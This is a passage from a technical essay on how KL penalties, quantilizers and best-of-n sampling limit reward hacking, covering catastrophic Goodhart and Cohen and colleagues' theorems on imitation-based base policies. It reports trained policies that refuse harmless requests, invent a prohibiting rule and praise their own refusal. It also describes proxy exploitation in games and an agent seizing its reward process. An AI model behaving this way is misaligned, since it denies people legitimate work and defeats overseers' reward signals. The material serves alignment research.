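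As $c$ grows, the guarantee becomes useless. The base policy might sometimes do great hidden harm and at other times great hidden good, yet look fine on average, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones. Carey shows that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. If losses are limited but gains are not, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer between the two.

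This is a serious restriction for an agent that acts in the world at large, where an ordinary decision can have huge effects, good or bad. It seems more reasonable for a narrow job with a measurable result, where the agent only needs to do somewhat better than people and the worry is side effects.

### The average ratio and the largest ratio

A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. It can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to at most one in 100,000. A limit of 2.3 nats on KL divergence alone allows that probability to rise to 20%, 20,000 times the quantilizer's maximum.

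The difference arises because KL divergence limits the average log-ratio between the two policies. In the worst case at 2.3 nats, the disaster has a log-ratio of 12.2 nats and happens in 20% of episodes. The other 80% have a log-ratio of −0.23, since the trained policy produces them slightly less often than the base does, which brings the average to 2.3. A quantilizer that uses its full 2.3 nats has that same log-ratio for every action it takes, so it can't offset a much higher log-ratio on one disastrous action with lower ones on ordinary actions.

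A cap on the largest ratio implies a cap on the KL divergence, because an average can't exceed a maximum. The converse is false, as the 20% figure shows. Information theorists call the logarithm of the largest ratio the Rényi divergence of infinite order.

A KL penalty of fixed strength does cap the largest ratio if the proxy reward itself has limits. The best policy multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and $Z$ is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, so no reply can become more than

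$$e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$$

times as likely. If the rewards span a range of $2.3\,\beta$, the cap is 10, as for the 0.1-quantilizer. In the shop, with ratings from 0 to 5, the cap at $\beta=1$ is 148, and at $\beta=0.5$ it is 22,000. Designers can tighten it by clipping extreme rewards or raising $\beta$, but the cap grows exponentially as they loosen either, and it applies to the exact best policy, which training may not reach.

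Adding a reward for humanlike behaviour doesn't necessarily cap the possible hidden loss. Carey points out that if an agent has a continuous range of actions and settles on the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to the demonstrations, it puts all its probability on an action whose base probability is zero. The ratio of the two probabilities is then infinite, so the possible hidden loss has no limit.

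### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a common way to improve a language model's answers without training it. It draws $n$ replies from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

This also caps the ratio, at $n$. The program can return a reply only if that reply is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n\,\pi_0(y)$. A one-in-a-million reply therefore has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of winning best-of-10, however highly the proxy rates it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability, assuming no two replies earn the same reward:

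$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that a fresh draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores lower. For the shop assistant, best-of-10 gives the false promise a probability of $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, about the same as the 0.1-quantilizer.

When every individual reply is unlikely, the ratio is close to $nF(y)^{n-1}$, a formula that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives for continuous rewards. With $n=10$, the best replies become ten times as likely, while a reply of median quality becomes about fifty times less likely. Best-of-$n$ therefore has no sharp threshold like a quantilizer's, and it still sometimes picks replies outside the top tenth.

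Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which researchers have often stated as the exact value. If the base policy tosses a fair coin and the proxy prefers heads, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For $n=10$, the bound is 1.4 nats, and a policy limited only by a KL budget of that size could cause the one-in-a-million disaster in 13% of episodes. So someone who knows only the divergence of a best-of-10 policy will greatly overestimate the risk.

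### What happened when Carey tried quantilizers

Carey compared quantilizers with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning in three games, using human play as the base. Each game had a proxy reward that an agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded being far to the right, and the reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In Hopper, where the goal is to move a simulated body forward, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the learner leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which the learner raised by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

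The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learner in all three games, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers earned somewhat less than imitation.

The theorem applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden cost of the bumper trick was never negative. But the theorem describes an exact quantilizer, while Carey's were neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring fraction of a limited set of human games (380 for Video Pinball). Their errors may have outweighed the benefit of selecting the best games. The experiments are small, with five runs per quantilizer, and they give much stronger evidence that a ratio cap beats unrestricted maximization of a bad proxy than that it beats using the base policy unchanged.

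### Power and danger

Jermyn (2022) raises a more basic objection in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, arguing that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than its base policy only to the extent that it becomes more dangerous. With $q$ near 1, it acts like an ordinary good person, who won't take over the world but won't solve hard problems in quantum chemistry either. Lowering $q$ makes both outcomes more likely. Building a quantilizer by sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a gain of $\log(1/q)$ nats takes about $1/q$ draws, so ten nats would take about 22,000 draws for each decision.

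This objection is partly correct mathematically. A ratio cap applies equally to every event, good or bad, so the chance of a brilliant solution can't grow by more than a factor of $1/q$ either. How much this limits performance depends on how often the base policy already succeeds. Suppose it completes a task one time in twenty and causes a disaster one time in a million. A 0.05-quantilizer with an accurate ranking succeeds every time, and its chance of disaster is at most one in 50,000. If the base policy succeeds only once in a million attempts, reliable success requires a $q$ of one in a million, and the cap then no longer limits the chance of disaster.

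In that second case, the outcome depends on how many of the rare successful plans are safe. If nine in ten of the plans that achieve the goal are unsafe, a quantilizer restricted to plans that achieve it will pick an unsafe one nine times in ten. Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* (2024), a toy model of how agents come to seek power, prompted the same observation that a quantilizer can do no better than a random plan that meets the specification.

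The factor $1/q$ is also a ceiling, and the chance of disaster rises by that much only if every disaster ranks in the top fraction $q$. If disasters were equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring actions, their rate wouldn't change. Jermyn expects worse because a smaller $q$ selects for more capable behaviour, and unusually capable plans may more often come from something other than a well-meaning person, such as a deceptive AI that the model has learned to imitate.

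A commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than a maximizer, not safer than the base policy, in cases where the base is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter worried more about unsafe bases, which no value of $q$ can make safe. Taylor had suggested another approach, "targeted impact", in which the agent has a low impact only within a specified domain and may have a large one elsewhere. Jermyn couldn't see how this would produce a different algorithm.

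The choice of prompt can weaken the guarantee. Asking a language model to write as the world's best biologist selects a small part of the text it might produce, much as a quantilizer selects a small part of the base policy's actions. Carey noted in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that such a model acts as a quantilizer whose $q$ is the tiny probability that a person would have written the prompt. Trust in human writing as a whole therefore gives very little reason to trust the reply. A base policy that only imitates trusted people has other problems even without a special prompt.

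One version of the idea doesn't need a trusted base. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. A maximizer may settle in one of these states and earn no true reward. The paper's quantilizing agent instead picks uniformly at random among the states with a high observed reward. If 5% of those are corrupt, it avoids them 95% of the time. The designers need to assume that only a small minority of the high-reward states are corrupt, but they don't need to know which ones. The guarantee becomes much weaker if the agent can't collect reward by staying in one place and has to spend most of its time travelling between good states.

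### Repeated choices

Capping the ratio for each decision does not impose the same cap on the whole episode. Suppose a purchasing program picks a supplier every week. The human buyers used to choose a certain supplier one week in ten, at random, and the firm gets into serious trouble only if that supplier is chosen six weeks in a row. Under the buyers' policy, the chance of this in a given six weeks is one in a million.

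Now suppose a 0.1-quantilizer makes each weekly choice, using a proxy reward that slightly favours the supplier. The supplier accounts for the top tenth of the base policy's probability, so the quantilizer picks it every week and the trouble is certain. Each choice becomes at most ten times as likely, but over six choices the probability of the whole sequence rises by a factor of a million. A factor of ten is about 2.3 nats, so six of them add up to 13.8 nats, the KL divergence at which a one-in-a-million event can become certain.

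If each week's choice did its own separate damage, the total expected damage would still be at most ten times the buyers'. The compounding matters only because the harm comes from the combination of choices. Designers who knew which combinations were harmful could penalize them directly, but quantilizers were appealing because they were meant to work without that knowledge.

One remedy is to treat the whole six-week plan as a single action, drawing plans from the buyers' policy and choosing at random from the best tenth. The chance of the bad streak is then at most one in 100,000. The drawback is that the factor of ten now applies to the entire episode. Spread evenly over a thousand decisions, it allows a KL divergence of only 0.0023 nats for each, so the agent can hardly improve on most of them.

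Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control (2018), one of the proposals collected on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, looks for a middle way. It assumes that the hidden harm is a sum of unknown penalties attached to single states of the environment, with later states counting for less. The agent chooses a whole policy to do as well as possible against the worst set of penalties that would cost the base policy no more than a fixed amount. This turns out to be the same as maximizing

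$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r(s) \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the hidden harm.

If the state in the purchasing example records how many weeks in a row the supplier has won, then "six in a row" is a state that the buyers almost never visit. The ratio becomes enormous if the agent visits it often, so the agent has a reason to break the streak. If the state records only the current week, it doesn't show the streak, and the protection fails. Kosoy showed that a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, which makes the method practical for environments with a modest number of states. But for a language model, each possible conversation so far is a state, and no program could list them all.

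## Does a KL penalty protect against a wrong reward?

The shop's false refund promise is a single known fault in the reward. A learned reward model can be wrong about any reply, and nobody has a list of its errors. It is hard to test whether a KL penalty protects against those errors, because the test requires knowing the true reward.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, and recorded the gold score throughout.

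The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They call the decline overoptimization. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method, and $R=0$ is the base policy's score. The team chose the formulas because they fitted the data, but the best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), also predicted the later results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

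The formulas imply that optimizing past the peak makes the policy worse, but that it stays better than the base policy over a wide range of KL divergence. The best-of-$n$ curve returns to the base policy's score at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. Reward hacking, as defined earlier, begins only beyond those points.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score declined more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

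*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is still uncertain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for the square root. Suppose true rewards under the base policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy within $K$ nats of the base, and for any $t>0$, they show that

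$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A gain of ten standard deviations therefore takes at least 50 nats.

The number of preference comparisons, $M$, sets another ceiling, which grows with the square root of $\log M$. The KL budget should then grow about as fast as $\log M$. In this model, 500 times as many comparisons justify adding only about 6 nats to the budget.

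Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data are much clearer evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The experiments reweighted or selected replies from a fixed pool and did not train a policy.

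### Is the penalty more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score at a given KL divergence did not measurably change, but the proxy score rose, widening the gap between them. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, which they describe as "akin to early stopping". They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

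Stopping early is still useful. But a developer who can't see the gold score doesn't know where it peaks, and a penalty strength chosen in advance is a guess.

Later work mostly supports this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, with a 14-billion-parameter model as the proxy judge and the much stronger gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They ran the training without a KL penalty and with $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and all five runs showed similar reward hacking. They put the penalty in the loss, where the usual estimator gives the wrong gradient, so a correctly computed penalty might do somewhat better.

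The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may take longer to reach that divergence. The measurements by Gao and colleagues contradict this for their setting, but they warn that their result may depend on the settings used, so the textbook's claim may hold elsewhere.

The penalty helps so little partly because it treats all departures from the base policy alike. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as controlling how far a policy moves but not in which direction. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold reward rose consistently under a KL penalty only when the policy stayed close to the base policy. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the region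 within a fixed distance of the base policy and the region where the reward model is reliable.

If the penalty works mainly by stopping training in time, a better signal for when to stop should work at least as well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, on a 7-billion-parameter model, stopping training when a detector flagged reward hacking gave better replies than a KL penalty did, as judged by GPT-4.

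A KL penalty can preserve bad behaviour that the base policy already has. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced the rate of reward hacking by about ten percentage points. Raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 removed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

In any experiment with a gold model, the policy can learn to fool the gold model too. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, this time without a KL penalty, and the gold judge rated the results very highly. One of these policies had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising the refusal. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy prohibited writing essays, and the gold judge gave this reply 9 out of 9. A rising gold score is therefore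 weak evidence that people would be satisfied.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the decline they observed. If the proxy equals a normally distributed gold reward plus such noise, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold reward, though by less than the proxy score rises.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study which errors a KL limit can handle. They write the proxy reward as

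$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the utility, meaning the true reward, and $X$ is the error. What matters is how quickly large values become rare under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,P(X>x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } s>0,$$

so that extreme values are more likely than under any exponential decay. A tail that shrinks like $1/x^2$ is heavy, while normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

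Their Theorem 1 states that if the base distribution $Q$ of rewards is heavy-tailed, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a distribution $P$ with a mean above $M$ and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)<\varepsilon$. So the average reward can be arbitrarily high even when the KL divergence from $Q$ is arbitrarily small.

The proof constructs such a distribution. Choose a desired gain $c$ and a high threshold $t$. Scale up the probabilities of all rewards above $t$, by the same factor, until they total $c/t$, and scale down the rest to make room. The new policy earns more than $t$ with probability $c/t$, so for large $t$ the mean rises by at least about $c$. If $\bar F(t)$ is the base policy's probability of exceeding $t$, the KL divergence is

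$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} + \Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}.$$

The second term goes to zero as $t$ grows. The first term is at most $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$ once $t$ exceeds $c$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $t$, so the first term goes to zero too.

The table gives the KL divergence needed for a gain of at least about 10, first for a tail of $1/t^2$ and then for an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$.

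| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding $t$ | Cost with tail $1/t^2$ (nats) | Cost with tail $e^{-t}$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case in the last row, the chance of an extreme reward rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The first term of the formula is 0.00016 nats, and the second subtracts 0.00001. The actual gain is about 20, because rewards above $t$ average $2t$ in this distribution.

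With the exponential tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ equals $t$, so raising the threshold does not reduce the KL divergence. Gaining 10 in expected reward requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats. The policy that reaches this minimum multiplies every probability by an exponential in the reward, as the best policy under a KL penalty does.

On the same $1/t^2$ distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer uses about 15,000 times as much KL divergence as the policy in the last row. But it raises the average reward only from 2 to 6.3, because it caps the largest ratio.

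Theorem 2 shows that if the base distribution is light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as that limit approaches zero. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. A model's reward depends only on the finished text, and each token it picks is added to that text, so token probabilities can be chosen to produce any distribution over finished replies, including the one in the proof.

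Now suppose that utility is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed. Some policies then have a KL divergence near zero and an enormous proxy reward, but by Theorem 2 their utility is barely higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Making $\beta$ larger doesn't help when the reward is heavy-tailed. The total $Z$ in the formula for the best policy is then infinite at every $\beta$, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

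"Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves nothing. The outcome can be worse if the error depends on the utility. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that maximizing the measure can do unlimited harm if the error's tail is thickest where outcomes are terrible for the true goal.

### What light tails guarantee

Theorem 4 gives the hopeful result that the expected utility of the best policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, if utility and error are independent and light-tailed and utility has no upper limit.

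The formula for the best policy shows why independence is so helpful:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{V(y)/\beta}\,e^{X(y)/\beta}.$$

If $X$ is independent of $V$ under the base policy, the last factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so the policy has the same utility as one trained on the true reward at the same $\beta$.

The error still increases the KL divergence. Let utility be normal with variance 1 and the error normal with variance 4. At $\beta=0.5$, average utility rises by 2 with or without the error, but the KL divergence is 10 nats with it and 2 nats without it. Under a fixed limit on KL divergence, average utility would therefore rise less with the error than without it. The argument also holds only if the tails shrink faster than any exponential, because with an exponential tail $Z$ becomes infinite once $\beta$ is small enough.

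Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They also warn that weaker assumptions often aren't enough, even when they seem to be. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of utility. Utility is normally distributed with variance 1. Replies with utility between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with variance 4, and the proxy scores all other replies correctly. A very high score then almost always comes from a large error on a mediocre reply, because replies good enough to earn that score are even rarer. However high the required score, the average utility of the replies that reach it stays below 1.

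*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and gives another example. For any given value of the goal, the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, but it is typically larger when the goal is low. Across all values of the goal, the error follows a power law, and the largest errors tend to come with the worst outcomes. Knowing how heavy the tail is therefore isn't enough to predict what optimization will do.

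### Are the tails of real reward models heavy?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. The Pythia model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's distribution was ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

Random tokens are an unrealistic base policy, so the team also had a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens. Starling's rewards for these sequences looked approximately normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy upper tail.

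Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards, using a method developed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama would produce it with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain about 0.026 in average reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could gain far more by always returning a reply from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 or so of Llama's replies.

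This is good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical threat for these two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and it measured the whole proxy reward, which only suggests how the error behaves. Rewards based on events in the world, such as profits, may well have heavier tails than a network's score for a piece of text.

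The measurements also don't explain why the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, which should not happen if reward models have light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on utility, since text that earns an unusually large error may also have features that people dislike. They say it is also possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find such errors in open models.

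### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that a policy with high reward, low KL divergence and no extra utility exists, but not that training would find it. In the last row of the table, the base policy produces the crucial replies once in a trillion attempts. A training run that sampled ten million replies from the base policy would have about a one in 100,000 chance of producing one. Such a reply would have a reward above a million, so anyone monitoring the rewards could easily spot it. But more moderate thresholds are easier to reach, and a policy that improves gradually may come to produce extreme replies that its base almost never gives.

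Kwa and colleagues expect that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the KL divergence will more likely both grow large, in which case utility may grow too. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did. For example, a policy might be able to adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Exploiting larger errors raises both the reward and the KL divergence, so to stay at the target the policy must lower the quality of its ordinary replies or exploit errors less often. Once most of the reward comes from errors, lowering quality loses less reward.

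The theorem doesn't apply to bounded rewards, because a bounded distribution can't have a heavy tail. Developers can bound a reward by clipping it or passing it through a function that levels off. This is harmless if the extreme scores are mistakes, but if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, clipping creates a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits could get the same reward for an enormous loss as for a large one.

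Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested how heavier reward tails affect actual training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small proxy reward model and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. To make the tail heavier, they raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This changes only the spacing of the rewards, not the order in which the proxy ranks replies.

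With these heavier tails and a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept growing while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. This shows that heavy tails can cause severe overoptimization in ordinary training, without one-in-a-trillion replies. It doesn't reproduce the theorem's near-zero KL divergence, because the policies moved steadily away from the base.

They compared the KL penalty with penalties based on Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$:

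$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, while higher orders penalize a few very large ratios more heavily. The policy in the table with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats has a divergence of 4.6 nats at order 2, and raising the threshold further hardly changes the order-2 value.

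With Rényi orders from 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how much the proxy reward can increase for a broad class of tails. This class includes some tails heavier than exponential but excludes power laws such as $1/t^2$.

In a second experiment, the heavy tail arose from an attack on the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, which can give high scores to nonsense text, received the policy's raw token codes directly. A separate reward model scored the decoded text as a check. Its score rose and then fell with a KL penalty, but levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4.

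Part of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty. All these runs used $\beta=1$, and the Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi penalty restrains the policy more at the same $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues had to create the heavy tails themselves because, as they and Kwa and colleagues agree, common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

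## What if the base policy only imitates the people we trust?

A KL limit keeps an agent close to its base policy. Designers would like to keep it close to what careful people would do, but they have no way to compute the probability that a careful person would take a given action. They therefore train a model to predict what people do and use it as the base policy. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution removes much of the KL limit's protection, and that better imitation restores very little of it.

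Let $\tau$ be the trusted policy, $\pi_0$ the base policy that imitates it, and $\pi$ the trained policy. Training $\pi_0$ to imitate $\tau$ reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which barely increases if $\pi_0$ gives a small probability to actions that $\tau$ never takes. The KL limit then keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ small. The designers also want $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ to be small, but the limit doesn't guarantee this, because $\pi$ can still take those actions.

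A trained policy can be close to the base policy, and the trusted policy can be close to the base too, while the trained policy is far from the trusted one. For example, the trusted policy could be a coin that never lands heads, and the base and trained policies could both be a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses. The KL divergence from the trusted policy to the base is then 0.001 nats, and from the trained policy to the base it is zero, but from the trained policy to the trusted one it is infinite. This can happen because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not guarantee that a triangle with two short sides has a short third side. The trained policy could even land heads one time in ten with a divergence from the base of only 0.37 nats.

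### Why a careful imitator keeps odd possibilities open

A good imitator has reason to give some probability to things its demonstrators never do. Suppose it is trained on transcripts of a shop's staff handling 998 requests to return opened headphones, and the staff never promise a refund. If it starts with a uniform prior over how often staff make such promises, Bayes' rule gives a probability of one in a thousand that they will promise a refund on the next request. An agent that always promises a refund then diverges from the imitator by 6.9 nats per request. Training on a thousand times as many transcripts, still with no promises, would only roughly double that divergence.

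On the first day the shop's payment system fails, the transcripts contain no direct evidence of what the staff would do, so a careful imitator must spread its probability over many guesses.

Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that does this ideally. It averages the predictions of many models $\nu$ of the demonstrators:

$$\xi(a\mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(a\mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the weight that Bayes' rule gives to model $\nu$ after that history. The set of models contains every one that a computer program can express, and each program starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. This scheme, known as Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical version of Occam's razor. A model that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight. No computer can run the scheme exactly, but it serves as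 an idealization of careful, open-minded prediction.

### A theorem about new situations

The length of the shortest program that computes something is its Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$. Let $U$ be the imperfect reward that the agent collects over its lifetime, and let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. Suppose $E$ happens after history $h$, and let $v$ be any value below the highest expected reward then available. Theorem 1 states that some policy $\pi$ earns more than $v$ while staying within

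$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d \;\text{ bits}$$

of the imitator for the rest of its life. The constant $d$ covers the code for searching through policies. The third term is there because the search needs a number that determines when to stop, and choosing $v$ suitably can make that number simple.

The proof builds the policy out of the imitator's own doubts. Take any program that models the demonstrators. Write a second program that behaves identically until $E$ happens and from then on pursues reward as well as it can. The addition takes at most $\Delta$ bits, where $\Delta$ is the right-hand side above, so the second program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. Until $E$ happens, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between them. Applying this to every program shows that at least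 a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight lies on "people will start maximizing reward now". If $\pi^*$ is the reward-seeking policy, then for every sequence of actions $a$ after $E$,

$$\xi(a) \;>\; 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a).$$

The log-ratio of the two policies therefore never exceeds $\Delta$ bits, and neither does its average, the KL divergence.

The agent can also copy the imitator until $E$ happens and only then switch to a different policy. By the chain rule, the copying uses none of the KL budget, so all of it remains for the switch.

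High reward is dangerous here only if errors in the reward make near-maximal scores bad. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent in the real world that could secure the highest possible reward by taking control of the process that issues it. A program that adds up rewards is very short, so $K(U)$ is small. The bound then holds even if the people in the training data would never take control of that process.

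How much this matters depends on the size of $\Delta$. Code for a search over policies would take hundreds or thousands of bits in an ordinary programming language, so the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats is unsafe. But the bound doesn't depend on the length of the agent's life. A thousand bits is 693 nats, or about 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions, which would look like a very tight limit to anyone who monitored the average.

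A quantilizer that chooses among whole episodes would protect better here than a KL budget, because it could make the switch at most $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the imitator.

### Why more data helps so little

In Theorem 1, more data for the imitator helps only indirectly. With more data, more things have already happened, so the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in a person's last month of life with the simplest one in the second month.

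Their Proposition 2 states that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. It therefore grows more slowly than the logarithm of the elapsed time, or even the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses events of the form "it is now step $T$", whose complexity is about $K(T)$. A typical 13-digit number takes about 40 bits to specify, but however many steps have passed, some later number has a short description, as $10^{100}$ does.

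No agent will run for $10^{100}$ steps, so the proof doesn't show that a simple new event will happen soon. The practical argument relies on experience. For example, developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still keep encountering road conditions that aren't in the data.

### Would another measure of distance work better?

Total variation distance, a common alternative to KL divergence, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any one event. Limiting it works less well than limiting KL divergence, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. Suppose the shop's staff never promise the forbidden refund, and customers give that promise the highest rating. Under a total variation limit of 0.05, the best-scoring policy makes the promise 5% of the time, whereas any finite KL limit prevents it entirely.

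Total variation measures how much probability moves, regardless of how unlikely the favoured action was before. The agent therefore does best to move all the probability the limit allows to the highest-scoring action. More generally, Theorem 2 in Cohen and colleagues shows that the only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are ones that maximize the expected proxy reward. If maximizing the proxy is the behaviour to avoid, this is the worst way to move that probability.

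### The silent teacher

To look for the same pattern in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, with Mixtral as its base policy. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

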